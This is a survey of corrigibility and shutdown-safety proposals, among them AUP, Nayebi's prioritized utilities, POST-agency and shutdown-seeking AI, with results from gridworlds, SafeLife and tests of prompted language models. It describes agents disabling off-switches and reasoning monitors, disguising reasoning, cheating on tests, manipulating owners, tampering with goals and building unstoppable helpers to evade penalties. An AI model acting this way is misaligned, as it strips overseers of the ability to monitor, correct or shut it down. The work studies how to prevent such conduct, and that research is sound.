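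Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds. In the first, the agent had to cross two tiles on the way to its goal, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down. Only one was an authorized shutdown channel, and the agent could disable either by pressing a button. Over 64 training runs, the transformed agents accepted the authorized shutdown in about 90% of runs, as often as the tile allowed. Every other design did so in less than 10% of runs. Agents that couldn't refuse would often disable the authorized tile instead.

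The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it should, because one rival had evidently not learned its best policy. That rival received a reward of 128 for accepting shutdown and only 32 for reaching the goal, so it should have accepted every time, but it accepted in just 9% of runs.

In the second gridworld, agents collected fruit, and picking a supervised unripe fruit usually led to a request to leave unripe fruit alone from then on. Transformed agents accepted at least 95% of these requests. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid the supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.3 supervised fruits, compared with nearly 8 for ordinary agents, and a third fewer ripe fruits. A robot that has to obey corrections may therefore learn to avoid situations where people correct it.

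Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, using only prompts. The models had to pass coding tests, which they could do only by cheating. A second model monitored their reasoning, and they would be shut down if it caught them planning to cheat. They could switch the monitor off with a command.

| | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Switched the monitor off | 73.4% | 1.0% |
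| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 17.3% | 0.1% |
| Cheated on the tests | 87.0% | 92.2% |

The prompt for the transformed goal told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to actually disable it, so the drop from 73% to 1% mainly shows that the models followed an instruction. Hudson expects training on the transformed reward to have a more robust effect than prompting, but the experiment doesn't test this.

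### Refusing to compare long lives with short ones

Elliott Thornley's proposal, POST-agency, changes the AI's preferences instead of its payoffs. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is one way the AI's entire run could go. The AI prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but it has no preference between a longer trajectory and a shorter one.

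Suppose the wire robot will run until either noon or evening. If it works honestly, it makes 5 units by noon or 10 by evening. If it spends time cutting the cable to its off-switch, it makes 4 by noon or 9 by evening. Cutting the cable loses one unit whichever time the robot stops, so the robot leaves the cable alone, even if cutting it would guarantee that the robot runs until evening. Unlike utility indifference, this approach adds no correction term to the robot's utility, so the robot has no such term to inflate by sabotaging its own shutdown.

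Hudson and Thorstad both object that such an AI may perform badly. Comparing plans over the same running time doesn't always settle which one to choose. Suppose one plan makes nothing by noon but 10 units by evening, and another makes 5 by noon and 6 by evening. The AI needs a further rule to choose between them, and this rule must not reward it for making a longer run more likely. If the rule gives both running times equal weight, the plans score 5 and 5.5, so the AI picks the second. But if there is a 99% chance that it will run until evening, the first plan would make 9.9 units on average and the second only about 6.

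Hudson also argues that POST-agency doesn't guarantee corrigibility, because the AI treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. If the owners press the button at noon and the shutdown fails one time in a million, the robot can still be running in the evening only if the shutdown fails. So when it compares lives that last until evening, it assumes the shutdown will fail and plans its afternoon on that basis.

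A change of goal raises a different problem. A robot that switches from paperclips to staples at noon can still run until evening, as long as it would have run without the switch. Since the running time is the same, the robot prefers to make more paperclips, so it would still have a reason to lock its goal panel. Its owners would have to switch it off and change its goal while it was off.

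## Can option preservation be joined to a guaranteed off-switch?

Under AUP, an AI can still disable its off-switch if its task is worth more than the penalty. Designers could prevent this by ranking accepting shutdown above the task, so that no amount of task reward makes up for resisting shutdown. They could also give option preservation its own place in the ranking. Nayebi (2025) works out such a design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* and proves several guarantees for it.

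### Five utilities in order of priority

Nayebi starts from Garber and colleagues' off-switch game, in which each side sees only part of the situation, and also lets the AI send the person a message. The AI maximizes a weighted sum of five utilities:

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

The weights get smaller from α₁ to α₅. The utilities are:

1. Deference: U₁ = +1 if the AI waits, and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off.
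2. Access to the switch: U₂ = −|chance that the switch works if the AI does nothing − chance that it works after the AI's move|.
3. Truthfulness: U₃ = +1 if everything the AI says is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: U₄ = −the average, over a set of auxiliary goals, of |expected value if the AI does nothing − expected value after its move|. Each goal's value lies between 0 and 1.
5. Task: U₅ = the value of the action if it goes ahead, or the value of being off if it doesn't. Both lie between −B and B.

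Nayebi calls U₄ a belief-based version of AUP, because the AI can't see the full state and has to average over the states it considers possible.

The weights must be far enough apart that the task can never outweigh the utilities above it. Nayebi gives three conditions:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

Here c is the smallest penalty, other than zero, that U₄ can impose. Suppose B is 10 and c is 0.1. The following weights meet all three conditions:

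| Utility | Weight | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 700 | 700 > 400 + 150 + 10 |
| Access to the switch | 500 | none beyond the ordering |
| Truthfulness | 400 | 400 > 150 + 10 |
| Low impact | 300 | 300 > 200 |
| Task | 1 | none beyond the ordering |

### What makes the AI wait

Under Nayebi's first theorem, which covers a single round, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch working, says only true things and minimizes its impact. Within those limits, it does its task as well as it can.

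The AI waits because U₁ rewards waiting. With the weights above, waiting is worth at least 700 − 400 − 300 − 10 = −10, even if the AI lies and does the most damage U₄ can register. Acting at once is worth at most −700 + 400 + 10 = −290. This comparison doesn't depend on what the AI believes about its goal, so the AI waits even if it is certain that the action is good and that the person will wrongly stop it. Nayebi thus avoids the problem of fully updated deference by stipulating a reward for waiting.

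AUP contributes nothing to this result. If the designers removed U₄, the AI would still wait. The weight on switch access doesn't appear in any of the three conditions either, because an AI that waits has already left the switch alone. Shutdown is also built into the model, so once the person chooses it, the AI switches off without any further decision.

Always waiting need not lower an AI's score much. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, an AI that always waited without sending messages scored 1 on average, and the best arrangement scored 1.75. If Nayebi's AI truthfully reports which code it has, the person can allow only the two good combinations, and the average rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

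However, the AI may prefer to say nothing, because U₃ counts an honest mistake as a falsehood and gives silence the full score. With the weights above, a statement that has a 3% chance of being false reduces the expected total by 0.03 × 2 × 400 = 24, while the AI can gain at most 20 on its task. It would therefore withhold anything it was less than 97.5% sure of, unless speaking reduced its impact, even if its owners needed the information to decide well.

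### What low impact adds

The proof uses U₄ only after the AI has settled on waiting and telling the truth. The AI then has only to choose between true messages, and under U₄ it chooses the one with the least impact.

This can go wrong if the message affects the person's decision. Suppose the wire robot asks to cut off a fifth of the coil, and its two auxiliary goals are the share of the coil still fit for staples and whether the switch works. If its owners approve, the usable share falls from 1 to 0.8 and the switch is unaffected, so the average change is 0.1 and the penalty is 300 × 0.1 = 30. The task can offset at most 20 of that penalty. On Nayebi's definitions, the robot would therefore prefer that its owners refuse, and would pick whichever true statement was most likely to make them do so. Refusing means switching the robot off, so it has a reason to bring about its own shutdown, which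 Soares and colleagues' third demand forbids.

U₄ also doesn't have to measure options. The original AUP compares how well the agent could do at each auxiliary goal, but U₄ compares how well each goal is met right after the AI's move. If the auxiliary goal is to have staples, bending the whole coil into paperclips brings no penalty, because there are no staples before or after. Scoring the share of the coil still fit for staples works better because that share already measures an option. Nayebi's proofs hold for any choice of auxiliary goals, including a set that protects no options.

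Nayebi changed the baseline between versions. In 2025, Nayebi compared the AI's beliefs after its move with its beliefs before the move, as if nothing else would happen in the meantime. This baseline could attribute a pallet's movement to the AI even if the pallet was moving anyway. In the version published in February 2026, Nayebi compares the AI's beliefs after its move with what it would expect if it did nothing for one step, as AUP does.

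### When the utilities are learned

In practice, an AI would have to learn the five utilities and plan imperfectly. Nayebi limits the resulting chance of failure, meaning that the AI fails to wait, lies or has more impact than it should:

chance of failure ≤ (planning error + 4 × modelling error) × (1/280 + 1/480 + 1/10)

The planning error is how far the AI's policy falls short of the best one. The modelling error is the largest gap between the learned total and the true total. The other three numbers are the safety margins that follow from the weights above. For example, the margin of 280 is the least that the AI gains by waiting (−10) instead of acting (−290).

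Guaranteeing a failure rate below 1% would require a combined error below about 0.095, even though the total utility can range from −1,910 to 1,110. This limit is so tight mainly because the low-impact margin is only 10. Multiplying the four upper weights by 1,000 would widen the margins, but equally inaccurate estimates of those utilities would then produce errors 1,000 times as large.

Corrigibility doesn't guarantee good results either. In Nayebi's example, an action is worth −2 and being off is worth −1. If the person approves everything, a perfectly corrigible AI produces −2. Nayebi rules out a negative average result for an AI that makes no errors by adding Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution.

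### Many rounds

Nayebi extends the design to AIs that act over many rounds and can create helpers. Here too, Nayebi stipulates that the action that creates a helper gives it the same five utilities.

In this setting, the AI might give up some deference now for a higher total later. To prevent this, each safety margin must exceed

2 × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. With the weights above, the smallest margin is 10 and the sum in brackets is 1,910, so γ must be below about 0.0026. Such an AI would care almost exclusively about the present step. Nayebi says that γ can be as high as one third if the smallest penalty is 1, but this overlooks the order of the weights. The weights on deference, switch access and truthfulness all have to be larger than the one on low impact, and they all count towards the sum, so γ has to be below 0.1 even in this best case.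 The AUP experiments used 0.996. For more far-sighted agents, Nayebi relies on capping rewards but doesn't work out what the caps would have to be.

If γ is low enough and the AI makes no errors, it never fails. If it does make errors, the upper bound on its failure rate grows by a factor of about 1/γ, or at least ten, each round. The bound soon exceeds 100% and becomes uninformative.

Two other guarantees are weak. Nayebi models gradual loss of control with a meter from 0 to 1. The theorem about this loss shows only that, over ten rounds without a failure, the chance of the meter passing 0.9 is at most 96%. The theorem on benefit to people requires the AI's worst expected result in any round to be at least B, the highest result possible.

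### Agents that somebody has modified

The guarantees assume that the five utilities stay in place. Nayebi proves that an ordinary reward maximizer would overwrite its own reward with a large constant if it could. His weighted sum of the utilities is also a single number, so a far-sighted AI that maximized it would have the same incentive to overwrite it, but the off-switch game doesn't include this action. Nayebi proposes building the utilities in permanently, and the 2026 version adds an auxiliary goal that penalizes changes to them.

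An outsider might still change the agent, and Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, one could build an agent that runs it, does nothing else in the meantime, and disables its own off-switch if the program finishes. This agent violates corrigibility only if the program finishes, so a checker that worked for every agent could tell whether any given program ever finishes. That is the halting problem, which no program can solve. Engineers may still be able to verify a particular agent that they have built to be easy to check.

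Nayebi also argues that checking becomes feasible over a limited number of steps. But the test in his proof runs the agent repeatedly and classifies it as safe if the estimated rate of violations is below one quarter. An agent that misbehaved in one run out of ten would usually pass, even though he defines safety as a zero chance of misbehaving.

### Does shutdown need strict priorities?

A weighted sum keeps its priorities in order only while the task's value stays within fixed limits. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that shutdown needs a priority that no amount of other value can outweigh. Suppose obeying a shutdown instruction is worth 1,000 and each finished task is worth 10. A robot that could finish 101 more tasks by staying on would do so, because those tasks are worth 1,010. Making obedience infinitely valuable doesn't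 help, because good and bad ways of doing the job would then both total infinity, and the robot would have no reason to prefer the good ones.

The paper's solution is to give each outcome two numbers and compare the second only if the first is tied, much as a dictionary orders words. The first number is 1 if the robot follows the person's instruction to shut down or stay on, and 0 otherwise. The second is the value of the task. An outcome of (1, 5) therefore beats (0, 1,000,000), and (1, 8) beats (1, 5). Such utilities are non-Archimedean, meaning that no number of lower-ranked gains adds up to a higher-ranked one.

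The paper's other two requirements concern the task. The robot must represent its uncertainty about what a fallible person wants, or it will have no reason to leave decisions to them. It must also allow for incomplete preferences, where a person can't rank two options. If the wire robot's owners can't compare sturdy paperclips with cheap ones and it forces them to choose, they may answer differently each time. The robot would mistake their inconsistency for carelessness and defer to them less.

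These arguments support putting obedience at the top of a ranking like Nayebi's, but they don't cover everything corrigibility requires. The pair of numbers determines how the robot should respond to an instruction, but not whether it should influence which instruction it gets. Suppose obeying "stay on" gives the wire robot (1, 10), obeying "shut down" gives it (1, 0), and the two are equally likely, so it expects (1, 5) on average. If it can give up 1 unit of work to make sure its owners say "stay on", it gets (1, 9) instead. The paper acknowledges that its model leaves out time, and that an AI might give up something now to manipulate its button later.

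The arguments also don't show that low impact should outrank the task. According to the paper, strict priorities cause trouble when outcomes are uncertain. A robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive for coffee, because driving always carries some risk of killing somebody. Shutdown is easier to handle because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, for example by having a qualified pilot on board when they switch off an aircraft's autopilot.

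Low impact is closer to the driving case, because almost any useful action affects some auxiliary goal a little. The original AUP would let the robot cut off a fifth of its coil for a small penalty, but Nayebi's weights make that penalty larger than any reward the robot could get from the task. Nayebi suggests ignoring penalties below a threshold or rounding them to fixed steps. A threshold would permit some ordinary work, but rounding would make the problem worse. The formula rounds up, so even the slightest effect would count as a full step.

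### Averaging over future goals

Designers could change whose utilities the AI counts instead of ranking utilities. Goldstein's *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI [Feedback Draft]* adapts a theory by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew about choices that change what a person values. The AI judges each action by a weighted average of its present utility function and the one it will have afterwards.

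In Goldstein's example, an AI has made 500 paperclips, each worth 1 to it. If it keeps its goal, it will make 500 more. If it lets people change its goal, it will make 500 staples, each worth 10 under the new goal.

| Choice | Present goal's value | Future goal's value | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Switch to staples | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

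An ordinary maximizer considers only the first column and refuses the change. Goldstein's AI accepts the change and would also have a reason to save wire for later. If the wire robot knew that it would switch to staples at noon and that each unit of staples would then be worth 3, making 10 units of paperclips first would average (10 + 0)/2 = 5, while saving the wire for 10 units of staples would average (0 + 30)/2 = 15.

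According to Goldstein, this result holds only if the AI trusts people to install the new goal as promised and the new goal is "sweeter", meaning it gives more utility for similar work. In the example, each staple has to be worth more than 3. At 1 per staple, switching gives an average utility of only 500, so the AI refuses.

Sweetening gives the AI a reason to tamper with its own goal. If it changed its utility function to value each paperclip at 10, its 1,000 paperclips would have an average value of (1,000 + 10,000)/2 = 5,500. If people alone could make this change, the AI would have a reason to manipulate them into making it. Goldstein proposes two remedies.

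The first remedy is to give less weight to sweeter goals. If V is the value of the 500 staples under the new goal, the AI is indifferent to the switch when the new goal's weight is 500/(V − 500). This weight is 1/9 if each staple is worth 10, and 1/99 if each is worth 100. But the right weight depends on the circumstances, as does the correction in utility indifference. If the weight is 1/9 and the AI expects to make only 400 staples, switching is worth 889 and the AI resists. Goldstein thinks that aggregation is more general than indifference because it covers any change of goal, not only shutdown. One reader replied that this limitation applies to Soares and colleagues' mathematics, and that other indifference methods can handle repeated changes.

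The second remedy is to judge actions that take a lot of effort by the present goal alone. The AI would count the new goal's value when deciding whether to accept an offer from people, which is easy, but not when deciding whether to manipulate them into making the offer, which is hard. This fails if the AI can change its goal easily, or if it can influence people through small, easy steps. Goldstein would also use the first remedy so that such steps would not benefit the AI. He suggests measuring effort by the amount of computation but calls his ideas for doing so sketchy.

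### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson 2024) proposes an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. Its designers put obstacles in the way and remove them once it has done its work. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe that the AI can open only by breaking a code. An AI that can't hack works for its owners in exchange for access. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, so the button also serves as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

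An AI with this goal has little reason to keep gathering resources to make sure it has succeeded, because it can't do anything once it is off. Goldstein and Robinson think this goal would be easier to train than the exact balance that utility indifference needs, since designers could reward the AI for pressing a button. But they warn that the AI might come to value pressing the button for its own sake, and disconnect it so that it could keep pressing.

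Soares and colleagues' objection to rewarding shutdown too highly applies fully here, because the AI has a strong reason to provoke people into switching it off. Instead of working until evening, the wire robot could set fire to the workshop at nine in the morning to be switched off sooner. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can make provocation a poor strategy. If the robot misbehaves, its owners could first reduce its computing power until it can do almost nothing, and complete the shutdown much later. Doing its job would then be the quicker way to reach its goal. They add that a failed design at least ends with the AI off, so its designers can try again. Their reply is persuasive for an AI that produces unpleasant pictures to annoy its users, but much less so for one whose first provocation does lasting damage.

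The AI also isn't fully corrigible, as Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge. It may resist people who try to replace its shutdown goal, because a different goal would make shutdown less likely.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, makes shutting itself down the AI's primary goal and its job a secondary goal, to pursue if it can't. The AI runs inside two nested enclosures, with the shutdown button between them. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability is enough to get through it. If designers fear that the AI will manipulate people, they could open the inner enclosure when it solves puzzles about human psychology that are easier than manipulation. An AI capable of provoking its owners would then have an easier way to shut itself down.

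Conitzer shows informally that developers using this method would never create a dangerous AI, but only under strong assumptions. He assumes that before building a dangerous AI, they test a weaker one that can already reach the button, that this AI presses it immediately, and that the developers then stop building stronger ones. Conitzer doubts that they would stop, since they could strengthen the inner enclosure each time an AI shut itself down before doing its job. He also describes an AI that works well for years, until people depend on it, and then finds a way to shut itself down.

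The AI might also do harm on its way to the button. Conitzer suggests adding methods that limit side effects, and cites AUP as one. The original AUP would help little, because it tracks only the AI's own abilities. If the wire robot presses the button at once, its attainable utility falls by 20 units. If it ruins the coil first, the total fall is still 20, because pressing the button then takes nothing more away, but the owners are left without usable wire.

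## What does it cost, and does it work outside small test worlds?

No agent can keep every option open, because useful work uses up things that other work would need. If the wire robot makes half the coil into paperclips, it has only half the wire left for staples. Work also takes time. Turner and colleagues point out that reading their paper leaves less time for learning woodworking, and that a person out hiking takes longer to reach the airport. Because goals are linked in these ways, AUP can use arbitrary auxiliary goals to protect the true one, but it also penalizes ordinary work.

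### How the penalty stops useful work

Suppose the wire robot earns 1 for making the whole coil into paperclips and proportionally less for part of it. Its auxiliary goals are staples and fish hooks, each worth 10 while the wire is unbent. If it bends a share f of the coil in one action, PENALTY is 20f and SCALE is 20, so its total is

f − λ × 20f/20 = f × (1 − λ)

The robot does best by bending the whole coil at λ = 0.99 and none of it at λ = 1.01, and no value of λ makes it prefer to bend half.

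The result is more moderate if the robot can bend only a little wire at a time. SCALE then shrinks as the coil does, so the penalty for each further piece grows. When a share r of the coil remains, bending a small piece d earns d and loses λ × d/r, so the robot stops when r falls to λ. At λ = 0.67, it uses a third of the coil.

A similar calculation explains why the agents in the first gridworlds never finish their task once λ is above 1. Reaching the goal square ends the episode, so each auxiliary Q∗ for that action is 0, which gives

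PENALTY = |0 − Q₁(s, ∅)| + |0 − Q₂(s, ∅)| + … = SCALE

R_AUP = 1 − λ × SCALE/SCALE = 1 − λ

The auxiliary values cancel out, so the threshold is 1 whichever random goals the experimenters draw. The agent receives this penalty even if it has damaged nothing.

The threshold depends on the size of the reward. If the goal square were worth 2, the agent would finish its task at any λ below 2. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note that λ generally has to convert between the units of the penalty and the reward and also set the degree of caution. They also criticize the usual advice to start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does its job. Designers who lower it in fixed steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage, as happens with the coil when λ drops from 1.01 to 0.99.

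Paralysis is more likely in a chaotic world, where small disturbances grow into large ones. A single step by a robot may change the weather some weeks later. Almost every action then has a large impact compared with inaction. If the penalty's weight, λ, is high, the robot doesn't move. If the designers lower λ enough to let it walk around, the penalty may no longer stop it from causing a hurricane. Lindner and colleagues add that the problem gets worse as an agent gets better at prediction, since it foresees more of what each step will change. The problem matters less if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have such unpredictable effects.

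One possible remedy is to compare probabilities instead of particular futures. If the chance of rain on a given day next month is 30% whether or not the robot moves, then moving doesn't count as affecting the rain, even if it changes which days turn out wet. Armstrong and Levinstein had argued for using probabilities in their work on low impact, but in 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that did so. AUP already averages over random outcomes when it calculates attainable utility, so it gets some of this benefit if the agent's model treats the weather as random.

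### Which options are worth keeping?

Measuring how much an agent changes its environment doesn't show whether the changes are bad. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction produces a tonne of toxic waste and another produces five tonnes of oxygen, with the same output of the product, the AI chooses the toxic reaction because it releases less mass. Raising λ, the weight on the penalty, eventually makes the AI shut the plant, and lowering it never makes the AI prefer the oxygen reaction. The same kind of penalty would discourage an AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

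AUP can distinguish between the two reactions if some of its auxiliary goals need clean water. But then somebody has to decide which goals matter, which Lindner and colleagues regard as an open problem. Choosing the goals brings back part of the specification work that AUP was supposed to avoid.

A broad set of goals creates a different problem, because it may include some that nobody should pursue. Suppose the workshop contains a canister of poisonous gas, and releasing the gas is one of three auxiliary goals, each worth 10. The owners ask the robot to neutralize the gas. Doing so lowers the value of the gas-release goal from 10 to 0, so at λ = 0.67 the robot incurs a penalty of 0.67 × 10/30 = 0.22. It will refuse the job if the job is worth less than 0.22.

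A defender of AUP can reply that an unused option harms no one. The robot earns nothing for releasing the gas, because AUP only requires it to stay able to pursue its auxiliary goals. AUP also penalizes gains in ability, so it discourages the robot from acquiring new dangerous abilities. An agent that maximized its options might instead collect more canisters.

The reply is convincing only while the robot's goal stays harmless. The robot preserves options because its goal may change, and a thief or a careless owner could also give it a new one. The gas would still be there after either change. Designers can leave obviously dangerous goals off the list, but this helps only if no harmless goal on the list needs the same materials.

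### Helpers that gain power

In 2020, Armstrong described a loophole that doesn't depend on a poor choice of goals. AUP measures what the agent itself could do, so an agent can build a helper that becomes powerful while the agent's own measured ability stays the same.

The simplest example, in *Appendix*, is a robot that has to press a blue button at the end of a very long corridor. Glowing squares in alcoves along the way permanently give a robot the ability to teleport, which stands for becoming very powerful. To discourage this, the designers choose one auxiliary goal, which is to stand on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach. The robot starts two moves from a glowing square and would need a third move to teleport. With γ = 0.9, its attainable utility for the red button is 0.9³, or about 0.73. Moving one step closer to a glowing square would raise this to 0.81, and moving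 one step away would lower it to 0.66. If λ is high, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest glowing square.

Suppose parts for a second robot are within reach. The first robot can build a helper without changing its own distance from the glowing square, so its figure stays at 0.73. The helper then steps onto the square, teleports to the blue button and presses it. Meanwhile the first robot does nothing, which never brings a penalty under the stepwise baseline. The first robot gains from this plan if walking to the button would take at least three turns longer than building the helper.

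The wire robot could use the same trick to get a second coil. Its auxiliary goals are again staples and fish hooks:

| Who fetches the second coil | Robot's staples | Robot's fish hooks | PENALTY | Coils available for paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| A helper that obeys the robot | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| A helper that ignores the robot and locks the coil away | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

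The robot avoids the penalty only by giving up control of the helper, which makes the loophole worse for the robot's owners. If they switch the robot off, the helper keeps making paperclips. The robot's own attainable utility after a shutdown is zero with or without a helper, so AUP doesn't penalize it for building one that nobody can stop. Such a helper violates Soares and colleagues' requirement that helpers obey shutdown commands too.

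In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong finds that penalties on losses mostly still work when an agent has a helper. In one of his examples, the helper needs the robot's only pair of legs. Without them, the robot can't reach the red button, so it incurs a penalty unless the helper stays close enough to go there on the robot's orders. Helpers therefore let an agent become stronger than the penalty was meant to allow, but not weaker. Relative reachability, which penalizes only losses, keeps most of its effect, while AUP largely loses its limit on power, the part that makes an agent accept shutdown.

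Simulating several steps of inaction restrains a helper to some extent. The robot does nothing once it has built the helper, so the helper can't tell a simulated future from the real one and can't behave well only in the simulation. But this restriction is weaker than the original one, because the penalty was supposed to keep the robot from becoming able to press the red button, and now it only keeps the helper from pressing it.

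An agent can also evade AUP without a helper by restricting its own future actions, because AUP measures what the agent could do in future. A wire robot with staples as its only auxiliary goal could fit its staple cutter with a stop that jams it after 10 units, then fetch the second coil. Its measured ability to make staples would stay at 10 units, although it could now make 20 units of paperclips.

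A large auxiliary set makes the loophole harder to use, because the agent has to hold many figures steady at once. Armstrong answers that a capable agent also has more ways to do this, and that it only has to reduce the penalty. He used diagrams and mathematics and didn't train any agents, so his examples show that an agent would gain by using the loophole, but not how easily a learning system would discover it.

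### Proposed repairs

The most direct repair would be to count the helper's abilities as well as the agent's, but this requires defining a helper, which Armstrong considers very hard. For example, the robot could achieve its goal by setting a boulder rolling past the red button, and it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could do if it decided to turn. Counting the abilities of everything nearby would mean counting people's abilities too. One reader of Armstrong's post suggested removing the comparison with inaction from the formula, but then noticed that this would give the agent a reason to stop people from getting better at the auxiliary goals.

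Designers could instead penalize changes in the world itself, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed. This penalty applies no matter who causes the change, so an agent can't avoid it by building a helper. But this kind of penalty is also the most likely to paralyse an agent in a chaotic world.

Turner's answer was to replace the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task. A helper can't make the agent much better at its task while keeping its measured ability at that task low. After several further changes, his penalty was

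λ × max(V∗ after the action − V∗ after doing nothing, 0) / (V∗(s) − Q∗(s, ∅))

with both terms in the numerator averaged over chance. The numerator is the agent's gain in future ability to do its task, and the denominator is what it loses by doing nothing for one step. Finishing the task doesn't increase this ability, so an agent can finish at any λ without incurring a penalty for it. In the Correction gridworld, the agent disabled its off-switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, whereas the original one-step penalty failed at any λ up to 1.

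The new formula still compares each action with doing nothing, and Armstrong found a way to exploit this. The agent programs its helper to hold the agent back for one turn if the agent finishes building on time, but not if it finishes a turn late. Continuing to build then has the same expected value as pausing for a turn at every stage, so building incurs no penalty. Once the helper exists, the agent does nothing forever.

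Critics also objected that the repair gives up the protection against side effects. Breaking a vase doesn't make an agent better at its task, so the agent incurs no penalty. One critic wrote that, by the same reasoning, the formula wouldn't penalize an AI for causing a pandemic. In a reply to *Appendix*, Turner described the gap between an agent's measured power and its real power as the main open problem for such penalties.

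Lindner and colleagues found further problems in earlier fixes. Krakovna and colleagues had suggested rewarding a lasting result, such as a vase that stays safe, so that the agent wouldn't undo its work. But an agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a new reason to avoid shutdown. The simulations of inaction also give wrong results for any action that needs a second one to complete it. If a robot jumps and the simulation then has it do nothing, it can't prepare to land, so the simulation shows every jump ending in a fall.

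They suggest that an agent could treat a high penalty as a signal to ask its designers for feedback. The wire robot would ask before heating its whole coil, so the decision would no longer depend on λ alone. This wouldn't help with a carefully built helper, because the penalty would stay too low to prompt a question.

### SafeLife

The gridworlds that Turner and colleagues used in 2019 had dozens of states. In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of worlds with billions of states. Wainwright and Eckersley had based SafeLife on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so one disturbance can spread far. An agent can disturb a moving pattern just by walking up to it.

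The agent earns reward for building grey cells in marked areas or removing red cells. Its reward ignores green cells. The experimenters scored side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to the score.

Random goals like the earlier ones would have been too hard to learn in worlds this large. Instead, the agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which became the reward for the only auxiliary goal. The agent then spent a million steps learning the values for this goal. In most tasks, it spent another 3.9 million steps learning the task with the penalty, as λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

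Compared with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty, AUP produced these results:

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the plain agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build cells | 28% | higher |
| Build cells among more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Build cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks and lowered reward in only one. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must make an agent worse at its task. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty also helped the agent learn its task, so some of the improvement may have had little to do with preserving options. Agents with a cruder penalty on every changed cell caused fewer side effects than AUP agents in two of the tasks, but they earned less reward, and usually none when new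 cells appeared at random.

A second experiment varied the settings on the first task:

| Setting | Side-effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| One auxiliary goal, λ up to 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| One auxiliary goal, λ up to 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| One auxiliary goal, λ up to 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| One auxiliary goal, λ up to 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Two auxiliary goals, λ up to 0.1 | 2.42 | 29.6 |
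| Four auxiliary goals, λ up to 0.1 | 3.77 | 9.6 |
| Eight auxiliary goals, λ up to 0.1 | 1.27 | 0.2 |

The standard setting removed about half of the side effects in this experiment, compared with almost three quarters in the first. At λ = 5, the agent gets a perfect safety score because it stops moving.

With four auxiliary goals, the agent lost two thirds of its reward and caused more damage than with one. This surprised Turner and colleagues, since more goals had helped in the gridworlds. According to the paper, all the auxiliary goals in this comparison reward the same single number, so adding more should have made little difference. The failures therefore probably come from errors in the learned values, not from the goals.

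The agents in the first experiment were also tested in the same eight worlds they trained in. When every episode took place in a new world, the plain agent scored 5.04 for side effects and earned a reward of 32.1. The best AUP agent, whose network compressed each view into 16 numbers instead of one, scored about a fifth lower for side effects, at 3.95, and earned 32.0. When the network used a single number, the side effects were about the same but the reward fell to 26.1.

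These tests had no off-switch and no change of goal, and the agents couldn't build helpers. The results suggest that AUP can limit one kind of damage in a complicated world, but they don't show whether it makes an agent easier to correct. The penalty doesn't prevent damage while the agent is still learning. Turner and colleagues warn that where AUP lowers performance, developers may be tempted to drop it to stay ahead of competitors.

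### Tests with language models

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) reuses parts of AUP. Its agent compares the imagined value of an action with that of doing nothing, using the stepwise baseline, and is penalized only for harmful changes. This kind of penalty is better suited to preventing side effects than to making an agent accept shutdown, because agents that counted only losses disabled their off-switch in the Correction gridworld.

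No published work seems to have trained a language model with an AUP penalty. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents in evaluations. One such test, ToolEmu, replaces the agent's tools with a language model that imitates them. Other methods control the agent from outside. Progent limits each tool use to the privileges it needs, and POLAR blocks actions that are hard to reverse. POLAR shares an aim with option preservation, but it gives the agent itself no reason to avoid those actions.

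Even a well-trained agent would need to know what its tools do to work out which options a command would remove. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites a census of 98,291 registered tools, which found that many provide information about their effects, but not in enough detail to show what a particular use will do.

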